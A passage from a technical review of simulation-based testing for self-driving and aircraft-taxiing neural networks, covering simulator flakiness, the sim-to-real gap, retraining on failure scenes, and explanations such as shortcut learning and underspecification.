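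Other setups are more stable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results, though those runs used different driving software and easier traffic. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were unstable, depending on how failure was defined. Even so, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that unstable results can significantly affect tools that search for failures at random.

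Comparing a simulator with a track is harder when results vary between runs. If a test fails in half of all runs both in simulation and on the track, one simulated run and one track run will give different results half the time, even if the simulator is perfect. The GoMentum table has one simulated result per test, so some of its mismatches could come from this variation. It would be better to run each test many times in both places and compare the failure rates.

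Some simulated failures come from bugs in the simulator, such as the CARLA steering fault that DriveFuzz exposed. CARLA 0.9.15 also has a known collision-detection fault, which Osikowicz and colleagues think may explain why its collision counts vary so much.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and giving more weight to results that both produce. This should remove many failures caused by a bug in one simulator, but it is less likely to remove errors that both simulators share, such as images that don't look like photographs.

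### Rendered images and real cameras

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated the effect of artificial-looking images from errors in the simulated car's motion. The study ran two kinds of driving software on a small physical car on indoor tracks and on a simulated copy of the car. One was an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and was trained on real images from the first of two rooms. The other finds obstacles in LiDAR data with a standard clustering algorithm and plans a path around them.

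They tested each in up to four ways. Between full simulation and a fully real test, they had the real car drive on simulated sensor data, and then on real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. These are the numbers of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

| Software and course | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, obstacles added to real sensor data | Fully real |
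|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR software, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR software, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
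| LiDAR software, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The second row shows a clear false alarm. The car left its lane in every run in which the network received simulated images, even when the car was real, but in no run with real camera images. The simulated images therefore caused the failures, rather than the simulated car's motion.

In the unfamiliar room, the network failed every real run but none of the simulated ones, so the simulation results gave false confidence. The researchers think the simulated room lacked the visual changes that caused the network to fail in the real one.

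The simulator also missed failures on the bend by the LiDAR software, which uses no trained network to find obstacles. When the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, it passed all eight real runs, so the failures came from perception. The simulated LiDAR data was apparently too clean to cause them. The difference between no failures in eight runs with true positions and four in eight with LiDAR could still be due to chance (p is about 0.08), but the runs with added obstacles also produced four failures, at similar places.

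The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate, with a left-turn radius 45% smaller than the real car's. But when the planner was given the true obstacle positions, the greatest gap between the simulated and real paths on the bend course fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m, so perception errors accounted for most of the difference on that course. The tests used a small indoor car at walking pace, so they can't establish whether the same holds for a full-size car on a wet road.

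Neural rendering of real drives reduces the difference between simulated and real images, as NeuroNCAP's comparison of the two suggested. But the comparison used only views along the recorded route, and it didn't cover the views a car has after a swerve or how realistic an inserted vehicle looks.

Physical evidence is also scarce for neural rendering. In the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues counted only six studies that used it, out of 179 that tried to make simulation more realistic. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that Gaussian splatting, a recent form of neural rendering, still has trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. These are opinions rather than measurements, but reflections matter for tests on wet roads.

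### Failures seen on real vehicles

Among the simulated failures, Apollo's trouble with pedestrians has the strongest support from track tests. On the track, Apollo 3.5 stopped detecting a pedestrian before a collision, as Apollo 7.0 did in the SimsV simulations. Apollo 3.5 also switched between yielding and going first, a fault that ROCAS traced in 36 simulated accidents with Apollo 7.0. The scenes and software versions differed, so the track tests showed the same kinds of failure but did not reproduce the simulated crashes.

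In the road tests, the Volkswagen Passat hit an obstacle only after software had altered its camera images. The map errors that Wang and colleagues studied also appeared in footage from a real car, but no car used those maps to drive.

The cut-in, lane-change and merging scenarios described earlier were not also tested on a track. The end-to-end models' crashes in NeuroNCAP, Fail2Drive and Safe2Drive also happened only in simulation. The small car's false alarm is a reason not to assume that all of these crashes would happen on a road.

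None of the studies that found TaxiNet's failures at shadows, crossing runways and side markings involved taxiing a real aircraft. Using rendered images is less of a problem in the side-marking tests, because the network in those tests was trained on images from X-Plane. But that training would make a real test harder to interpret, because every image of a real runway would differ from the training images, with or without a misleading marking.

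## Retraining on the failures

Once a search has found a kind of scene that makes a network fail, a simulator can render thousands more like it, each labeled with the correct answer. Training the network on these scenes often reduces the failures, but the network may get worse elsewhere or learn only the particular scenes in its new training set.

### New training sets for TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues used the scenario that had exposed TaxiNet's failures to make new training images. They kept the number of images and the training settings unchanged.

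For one version, they drew scenes at random from the whole scenario. For another, they used Halton sampling, which spreads samples more evenly than random draws do. For the last, they favored the stretches of runway where the network still did badly. Starts between 1,200 and 1,600 m, around the crossing runway, rose from 20% to 50% of the images, and starts in the first 400 m rose from 20% to 35%.

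| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random, whole scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread, whole scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted toward the hard stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain in the pass rate came from varied new images that weren't aimed at any failure. After retraining on them, the network performed about equally well all day under every type of cloud and no longer failed on clear afternoons. But part of the gain arose because the test runs came from the same scenario as the new images and had the same mix of positions, hours and weather.

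Retraining on either the random or the evenly spread images did not fix the failure at the crossing runway. After retraining on the weighted images, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed several meters from the centerline. Better training may not help much more where the runway markings disappear.

The weighted version also did worse than the other two over the rest of the runway. An overall pass rate can rise despite such a loss. A fifth of the test runs start between 1,200 and 1,600 m, so if the pass rate rose by 30 points there and fell by 5 points everywhere else, the overall rate would still rise by 2 points.

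The researchers also added 20% more images to the random set and gave the network already trained on that set 20 more passes through the data. Adding more random scenes raised the pass rate from 82% to 85%. Adding scenes from the conditions that VerifAI's search for failures had settled on left it at 82%, and adding images only from around the crossing lowered it to 73%.

Extra crossing images and extra training may have caused the drop together, or one training run may have gone badly. The crossing images don't explain the drop well by themselves. The stretch from 1,350 to 1,550 m supplies 10% of the random set, and the added images raised that share to 25%. The weighted set has the same share, assuming that it spreads starts evenly within each range, yet its network reached 86%. The extra training can't be the whole reason either, because the network that received more random scenes had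 the same amount.

### Small shares of hard images

Training adjusts a network's weights $w$ to reduce its average error $E$ on the training images. If a share $\alpha$ of those images shows the hard case, then

$$E(w)=(1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{ordinary}}(w)+\alpha\,E_{\text{hard}}(w)$$

Training can therefore reduce error on hard images even if error on ordinary images increases, and a larger $\alpha$ favors this trade-off more strongly.

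Fremont and colleagues improved the car detector SqueezeDet by replacing 5% of its training images (250 of 5,000) with images of overlapping cars. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on new images of overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9% and recall from 65.7% to 67.3%. Performance on ordinary images barely changed, with precision going from 72.9% to 73.1% and recall from 37.1% to 37.0%. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the precision gain on overlapping cars is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

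They also retrained the detector that had drawn three boxes around one car. This time they replaced 400 of 4,000 training images and tested the result on 400 images from the general scenarios:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| New scenes with one car close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
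| New scenes with one close car at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

For every 100 correct boxes, the original detector drew about 21 false ones. Training on close cars reduced this to 14, while training on altered copies of the failed image raised it to 27. The researchers attribute the increase to overfitting, meaning that the network learned details of one image that don't apply to others. All 400 copies show the same car on the same road in the same light. In the close-car scenes, only the distance was restricted, so the network couldn't do well by learning a particular car or background.

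The narrower scenario, which also restricted the viewing angle, helped less. Its gain of 1.1 points could be due to chance, since precision in the overlapping-car experiment varied by several points between training runs.

### When to aim at the failures

Even ordinary image augmentation, which crops, flips or blurs existing images, can help when it starts from many different images. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) compared this augmentation with adding only images that SqueezeDet got wrong. The paper's image generator pasted one to three cars onto one of 35 road backgrounds and varied properties such as brightness and the cars' positions. After training on 1,500 of these images, SqueezeDet had 98.5% precision on new ones.

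The researchers then searched for images on which precision or recall fell below 75%. They added 750 of these counterexamples to the training set and kept others for testing. On a mixed test set of counterexamples found by several search methods, the results were:

| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred training images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
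| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from evenly spread sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples from a search that concentrates on known failures | 78.4% | 78.7% |

The top row understates the original detector's performance, because the researchers chose test images that it had got wrong. The other rows show that retraining on counterexamples helped more than retraining on altered copies. Of the counterexample methods, the concentrated search improved recall the least. Sampling evenly gave better results, which Dreossi and colleagues attribute to its more varied images.

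The comparison doesn't include a version of SqueezeDet trained on 750 more random images, not selected for failure. In the TaxiNet experiment, adding more random scenes worked better than adding scenes aimed at the failures. But the TaxiNet network still failed in 18% of random runs, so random scenes included many of the conditions it needed to be trained on. SqueezeDet got only about 1% of the generator's random images wrong, so 750 of them would have included about eight failures. Broad new data therefore works best when failures are common or their cause is uncertain, while rare failures have to be searched for.

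Knowing what the failures have in common can reduce the number of images needed for retraining. Dreossi and colleagues identified car models and backgrounds that recurred among the counterexamples and generated 250 images with those features. Adding these images to the training set gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed test set, about the same as adding 750 counterexamples found by random sampling.

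*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) tested whether longer training alone could explain a detector's improvement. One copy of a detector continued training on its original 900 images, while other copies also trained on generated images. Training on the images that had caused errors improved detection.

### Searching again after each repair

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the search and retraining three times. Each search looked for images that the latest version of SqueezeDet got wrong, and half of them went into the next training set. The table gives each version's precision on the original test images and on counterexamples kept out of training:

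| Version of SqueezeDet | Original test images | Counterexamples from search 1 | Counterexamples from search 2 | Counterexamples from search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | | |
| Retrained once | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | |
| Retrained twice | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| Retrained three times | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Each retraining improved precision on the latest counterexamples without harming it on the original test images, but the next search found new failures.

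Each search selects images that the detector gets wrong, so the search time is better evidence of progress than the detector's precision on those images. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance, but it applies only to scenes the generator can produce, and every search used the same backgrounds and car models.

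### Dangerous scenes for end-to-end drivers

Emergencies are rare in the recordings used to train end-to-end driving models, so more recordings add few examples of them. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, generated 50 dangerous scenes for each of two models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. In about 96% of each model's collisions in NeuroNCAP, the photorealistic closed-loop test, the model had detected the other vehicle in at least half of the views between 5 and 35 m. The researchers therefore retrained only the planning part.

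Their search adjusts another vehicle's steering and acceleration to bring it into the tested model's path. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, so they ran the search without images. They copied the model's planning part and trained a small network to compute its input features from the true positions of objects. Searching for 50 scenes then took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 4,300 if they had rendered every candidate.

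For each attack, a separate program looked for a safe path that the model could learn as the correct response. The path had to stay at least 4 m from the other vehicle after a reaction delay of one second. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks that had no such path, so the model never trained on a collision it couldn't avoid. The remaining attacks made up about 14% of the training samples, and ordinary recordings made up the rest.

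They compared the results with those of other sets of 50 scenes, using three training runs for each. These are the collision rates in NeuroNCAP:

| Scenes added | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the car's own deviations, no dangerous vehicle | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Vehicles passing close to the recorded path | 19.1% | 38.8% |
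| Attacks on the other model | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Each model improved most when retrained on its own failures, and the difference was much larger for DiffusionDrive. The scripted scenes used a different method of choosing the safe path, which put them at a disadvantage. When Seyam and colleagues gave them the same kind of safe path as the attacks, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 30.8%, the same as with attacks on SparseDrive, so SparseDrive's failures helped DiffusionDrive no more than scripted dangers did. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) similarly found that a scenario generator tuned against one driving model mainly found that model's failures and didn't transfer to others.

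These 50 scenes also covered a wider range than the altered SqueezeDet image. Each started from a different recorded scene, and the search targeted attacks that differed in timing and direction of approach.

In Theocharous and colleagues' experiment with generated near-collisions, retraining helped SparseDrive much more than UniAD. UniAD's collision rate fell from 33.1% to 23.1% with stationary vehicles, but it rose from 90.2% to 94.0% with oncoming vehicles and slightly with crossing ones. SparseDrive improved in all three situations. The researchers had also given SparseDrive extra candidate paths for evasive maneuvers, but adding those paths without retraining raised its collision rate from 52.7% to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the retraining.

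SparseDrive did best after two passes through the training data and got worse with more. The researchers reported the two-pass version, so its 28.2% collision rate is somewhat optimistic if they used NeuroNCAP to choose it. Their SparseDrive also started from a much higher collision rate than Seyam and colleagues' did, so the two final rates aren't comparable.

Both studies checked the retrained models on real recordings from nuScenes. In Seyam and colleagues' tests, the share of planned paths that led to a collision barely changed, and the average path error rose by at most 0.06 m. Theocharous and colleagues' SparseDrive lost more accuracy in ordinary driving. Such recordings can show whether a model still drives normally but not whether it would now avoid a real crash. The closest evidence from a road comes from the Volkswagen tests, where the steering network improved after training on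 disturbed images rather than dangerous traffic.

### Testing a repaired network

A network that succeeds on a scene it was trained on may only have memorized it. Testing on new scenes sampled from the same scenario, as in the TaxiNet tests, rules out memorization of individual scenes but can't reveal failures in conditions the scenario leaves out.

Chakraborty and colleagues retrained a taxiing network on its original data plus images from dangerous positions at Grant County airport, collected in the morning and at night under a clear sky. After retraining, the set of starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway shrank by 20%. The network's estimation error also fell by 10% on 125 random runs in Atlanta, where none of the added images were collected.

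In the Atlanta tests, the retrained network did worse than the original from some starting states, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. The aircraft also still left the runway where another runway merged from the right, a situation missing from the added images. A separate network that Gupta and colleagues trained to recognize dangerous views similarly missed failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway, because none of its training runways had yellow lines.

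After retraining, engineers need to rerun the old scenario to measure improvement, search again for failures that the retraining introduced or left behind, and test in new places to check that the repair carries over. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a method that measures a driving model's failures after each round of training and uses them to choose the next scenes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, found that such repeated testing is still uncommon and that developers mostly use the feedback as a fixed dataset for a single round. Fremont and colleagues also completed only one round with TaxiNet, and their best version still failed in 14% of runs, which they call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

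## What the failures show about generalization

Retraining made several networks fail less often, but this improvement alone doesn't show why they had failed. Three common explanations are that the training data had a gap, that the network learned the wrong cue, and that its behavior outside the test set was an accident of one training run. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can sometimes distinguish between them.

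### Three explanations and their predictions

Missing coverage means that the training set had few or no images of the conditions in which the network fails, such as runways with afternoon shadows. Adding more images of those conditions should then fix the failure.

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. If a network relies on such a cue, changing the cue alone should change the output.

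More data won't necessarily remove a shortcut. Training on a million extra pictures with the stars in the same two corners would reinforce the same rule, while training on a few thousand with stars in all four corners would not.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that a training process can often produce many networks that are equally accurate on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. They call such a process underspecified. One of their examples is an epidemic model. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate

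$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.5 per day with a $D$ of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with a $D$ of 10 days. Both fit the early data, but the model predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in one case and 40% in the other.

The corresponding test for a network is to retrain it with a different random seed, which sets its starting weights, among other things. If the failure was an accident of one training run, it should occur under different conditions or disappear.

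The explanations can overlap. Position, shape and the number of white pixels all separate the stars from the moons in training, so the data don't determine which rule a network learns. If every copy of the network learns position, they will all fail on the same pictures, but if some learn shape, retraining with a new seed can remove the failure. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of variation in the language model BERT, where copies that differed only in their seeds relied on gender stereotypes about occupations to very different degrees.

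Successful retraining also fits more than one explanation of the original failure. New images of a runway with side markings would both fill a gap in the data and teach the network that a painted stripe isn't always the centerline.

### A robot in an office

The indoor robot that Chakraborty and Bansal tested chooses its route with a neural network. The network receives a camera image, the robot's speed and rate of turn, and the position of the goal. It outputs a nearby point to head for, called a waypoint, and a conventional planner calculates the path there. The researchers mapped which starting states let the robot reach its goal without a collision, using a grid of about 24 million combinations of position, heading, speed and rate of turn. Besides hitting furniture, the robot made three other kinds of mistake.

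In one hallway, the robot only had to keep going straight, but the network placed the waypoint inside the wall on the right. The robot usually managed hallways reasonably well, so the researchers changed this wall's color to that of a different wall. The network then placed the waypoint over the floor.

The wall's color therefore affected the output, as shortcut learning predicts. The network may have learned to treat certain colors as open floor. But missing coverage could produce the same result if the training images had few walls of the original color. Testing more colors would help distinguish these two explanations. A coverage gap should cause errors on many unfamiliar colors, while a floor-color shortcut should cause errors on colors common on floors, even if the network has seen walls of those colors. Chakraborty and Bansal tried one new color on one wall and didn't retrain the network,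 so underspecification also remains possible.

The robot also drove into a glass door with a low wooden frame. The researchers think the network ignored the door because the floor was visible through it. Treating visible floor as free space would be a useful shortcut in a building, since it is wrong mainly at glass. The researchers could have tested their explanation by making the glass opaque, but they report no such test. They also don't say how many glass doors were in the training images.

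The third mistake was to head for gaps too narrow for the 40 cm wide robot. Possibly none of the three explanations is right here. A single color image doesn't measure distance, so a narrow gap nearby can look much like a wider one farther away. If the image doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart, neither more training images nor a new seed will fix the problem. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest adding depth measurements, though they also think training near narrow passages might help. Comparing the two remedies would show whether the main problem was the sensor or the training.

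### Taxiing networks and detectors

The evidence that gaps in the training data caused failures is strongest for the taxiing failures caused by shadows. Removing the shadows eliminated the afternoon failures, and so did training on images from the whole day. He and colleagues' system was trained only on images from 9 am, and its afternoon failures fit the same explanation.

The side marking fits shortcut learning better, because the network's error depended on whether the marking was visible. But the two explanations are hard to separate here too, since a network trained on many such markings might have learned to ignore them. The crossing runway is more like the narrow gaps, since the markings disappear there and retraining on more images of the crossing only partly helped.

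There is less evidence on underspecification. Fremont and colleagues' own version of TaxiNet failed in much the same way as Boeing's, which suggests that the main failures were not accidents of one training run. Chakraborty and colleagues compared five versions of a taxiing network and found that they sometimes gave the same wrong answer in dangerous positions, which also suggests a shared cause. The versions disagreed in some safe positions, so their training had not fully determined their behavior.

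Retraining SqueezeDet on images of close cars reduced its extra boxes, as expected if the original training data lacked such images. Across training runs, its precision varied more on images of overlapping cars (a spread of 6.1 points) than on ordinary images (3.7 points). Underspecification would lead to a wider spread on unusual images, but with only eight runs, the difference could be due to chance.

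Different networks also fail on the same unusual poses. Alcorn and colleagues found that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of a shared cause, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects.

The networks chose from 1,000 possible labels. When ResNet-50 made a mistake, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases. For AlexNet, the figure was 10.1%. All three networks were trained on the same photographs, so they probably learned some of the same associations between shapes and labels.

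### Failures without an obvious gap in the data

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Sasaki and colleagues tested what happens when the training data have no obvious gap. They rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories, sampling the camera and lighting settings evenly across fixed ranges. They used the same surface material for every object and the same background for every image, so neither could serve as a shortcut.

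ResNet18, a small image classifier, was right on 75% of new images from its training ranges. The researchers started from correctly classified images and searched within those ranges for small camera changes that would produce an error. They found one for 71% of the images, and the average change was 1.83% of the camera's range.

Training images can be spread evenly across a scene's parameters and still be too sparse. Each scene had between 21 and 54 parameters, depending on the number of lights, so half a million images leave out most combinations. Madan and colleagues trained networks to separate two groups of random points and showed how quickly the need for data can grow. With 20 numbers per point, the networks became robust only after training on a very large set. With 100, they needed almost 100 times as many points, and with 500, even 10 million points weren't enough. Missing data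 may therefore cause a failure even when collecting enough to fix it is impractical.

The same task directly tests underspecification. The researchers chose a robust network for which the search found errors near only 14% of the correctly classified points. Training on newly drawn data lowered the share to 8%. Retraining with the same data and starting weights raised it to 22%, but new starting weights raised it to 99%. All the networks were more than 99% accurate on ordinary test points, so the usual test could not have distinguished the robust network from the others.

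### Connected regions and scattered points

Testers also need to know whether failures fill a connected region of the parameter space, such as a band of starting positions on the runway, or are scattered among passing tests.

Random sampling finds both equally well if they take up the same share of the space. The side-marking failure appeared about once in 145 runs, so a tester would need

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/145)}\approx 433$$

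random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The arrangement matters for other kinds of search. A grid is certain to hit a block of failures that is wider than the grid spacing in every direction, but it can miss any number of isolated points. After the first failure, a search that tries similar scenes will find more if the failures are connected. Scattered failures give it nothing to follow, and engineers can't describe them with a short rule or easily aim new training data at them.

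The taxiing and indoor maps show connected regions of failures, and Chakraborty and Bansal suggest using these clusters to choose new training images. Kim and colleagues found partial evidence of such regions for SqueezeDet. The detector nearly always failed in scenes that matched their rule for the traffic-island scenario, but it still passed more than half the time in scenes that matched their rule for the junction. The camera stayed in one place in each scenario, so the rules can't show how failures are distributed across camera positions.

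Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3 on objects in unusual poses and found that its correct answers clustered around certain rotations and close to the camera, while its confident errors were spread almost evenly over all positions and angles. For 83% of the poses sampled, it misclassified all 15 four-wheeled vehicles.

Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera settings that caused errors, but they plotted the camera's position, the point it faced, its rotation and its field of view separately. If an error requires a particular combination of these settings, a connected region of errors can look like scattered points in every plot. In the random-point task, where they could examine the boundary between the two groups directly, the errors formed a continuous zone beside it.

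The pattern of failures also depends on how the test is run. A taxiing aircraft hardly moves in response to one bad image, so closed-loop tests mainly reveal errors that persist across many neighboring views. Nearby starting points also lead to similar paths, so the failing ones tend to form connected regions. The taxiing maps could therefore look orderly even if the network made many isolated errors on single images.

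Passing a test on a single image can be weak evidence that a system will pass on similar images, as the 71% figure shows. Testers can check whether a result holds by making small changes to scenes that passed as well as those that failed.

### Larger and pretrained models

Developers now often start from a network that has already learned from a very large image collection, then train it further for their own task. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 copies of ResNet-50 with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. Apart from ordinary photographs, the test included images with strong artificial distortions and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The figures below are average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

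| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was much more accurate on every kind of difficult image, but its copies still varied more on most of these kinds than on ordinary photographs. The table probably understates this variation for BiT, because all its copies started from the same pretrained network. The comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

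Copies of a network with similar accuracy can fail on different images. On ObjectNet, two copies of BiT gave different labels to 25.3% of the images on average, compared with 6.4% of ordinary photographs. In some of these disagreements both labels were wrong, but retraining with a new seed could still change what a network does in a particular scene while leaving its overall accuracy almost the same.

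Madan and colleagues compared models of the same size. With pretraining, the share of images on which a small camera change could cause ResNet18 to make an error fell from 71% to 58%, although accuracy on ordinary test images rose by only one point. They also found small viewpoint changes that caused errors in CLIP, a much larger model trained on images and text, but they give examples rather than a rate.

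More recent results are mixed. The best of the vision-language models that Ollikka and colleagues tested in 2024 nearly matched people at naming rotated objects. In the 2025 *RotBench* tests, models instead had to identify how a photograph was rotated. Most could tell when a photograph was upright, and some could tell when it was upside down, but they had trouble distinguishing a clockwise quarter turn from a counterclockwise one.

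Fail2Drive's paired routes (2026) come closer to testing generalization in driving. Of the two vision-language-action models, Orion lost 12% of its success rate when the routes changed and SimLingo lost 31%. The three camera models without a language component lost between 20% and 24%, so the vision-language-action models had no consistent advantage. The models differ in design and training data, so these figures can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

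Much of this evidence comes from a few old or simple systems. TaxiNet was a prototype, SqueezeDet and Inception-v3 are around a decade old, and the indoor study tested one network. The failure rates therefore can't be carried over to current systems. These limits matter less for the claim that a network can do well on its test set while relying on the wrong cue, because one clear example is enough to show that this happens.

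Two newer models also behaved as shortcut learning predicts. At Fail2Drive's construction site, PlanT 2.0's score fell to 0 when only the cones were removed, and TransFuser++'s fell to 0 when only the warning sign was removed. But these are also research models, and the tests don't show how often current commercial systems depend on such cues.
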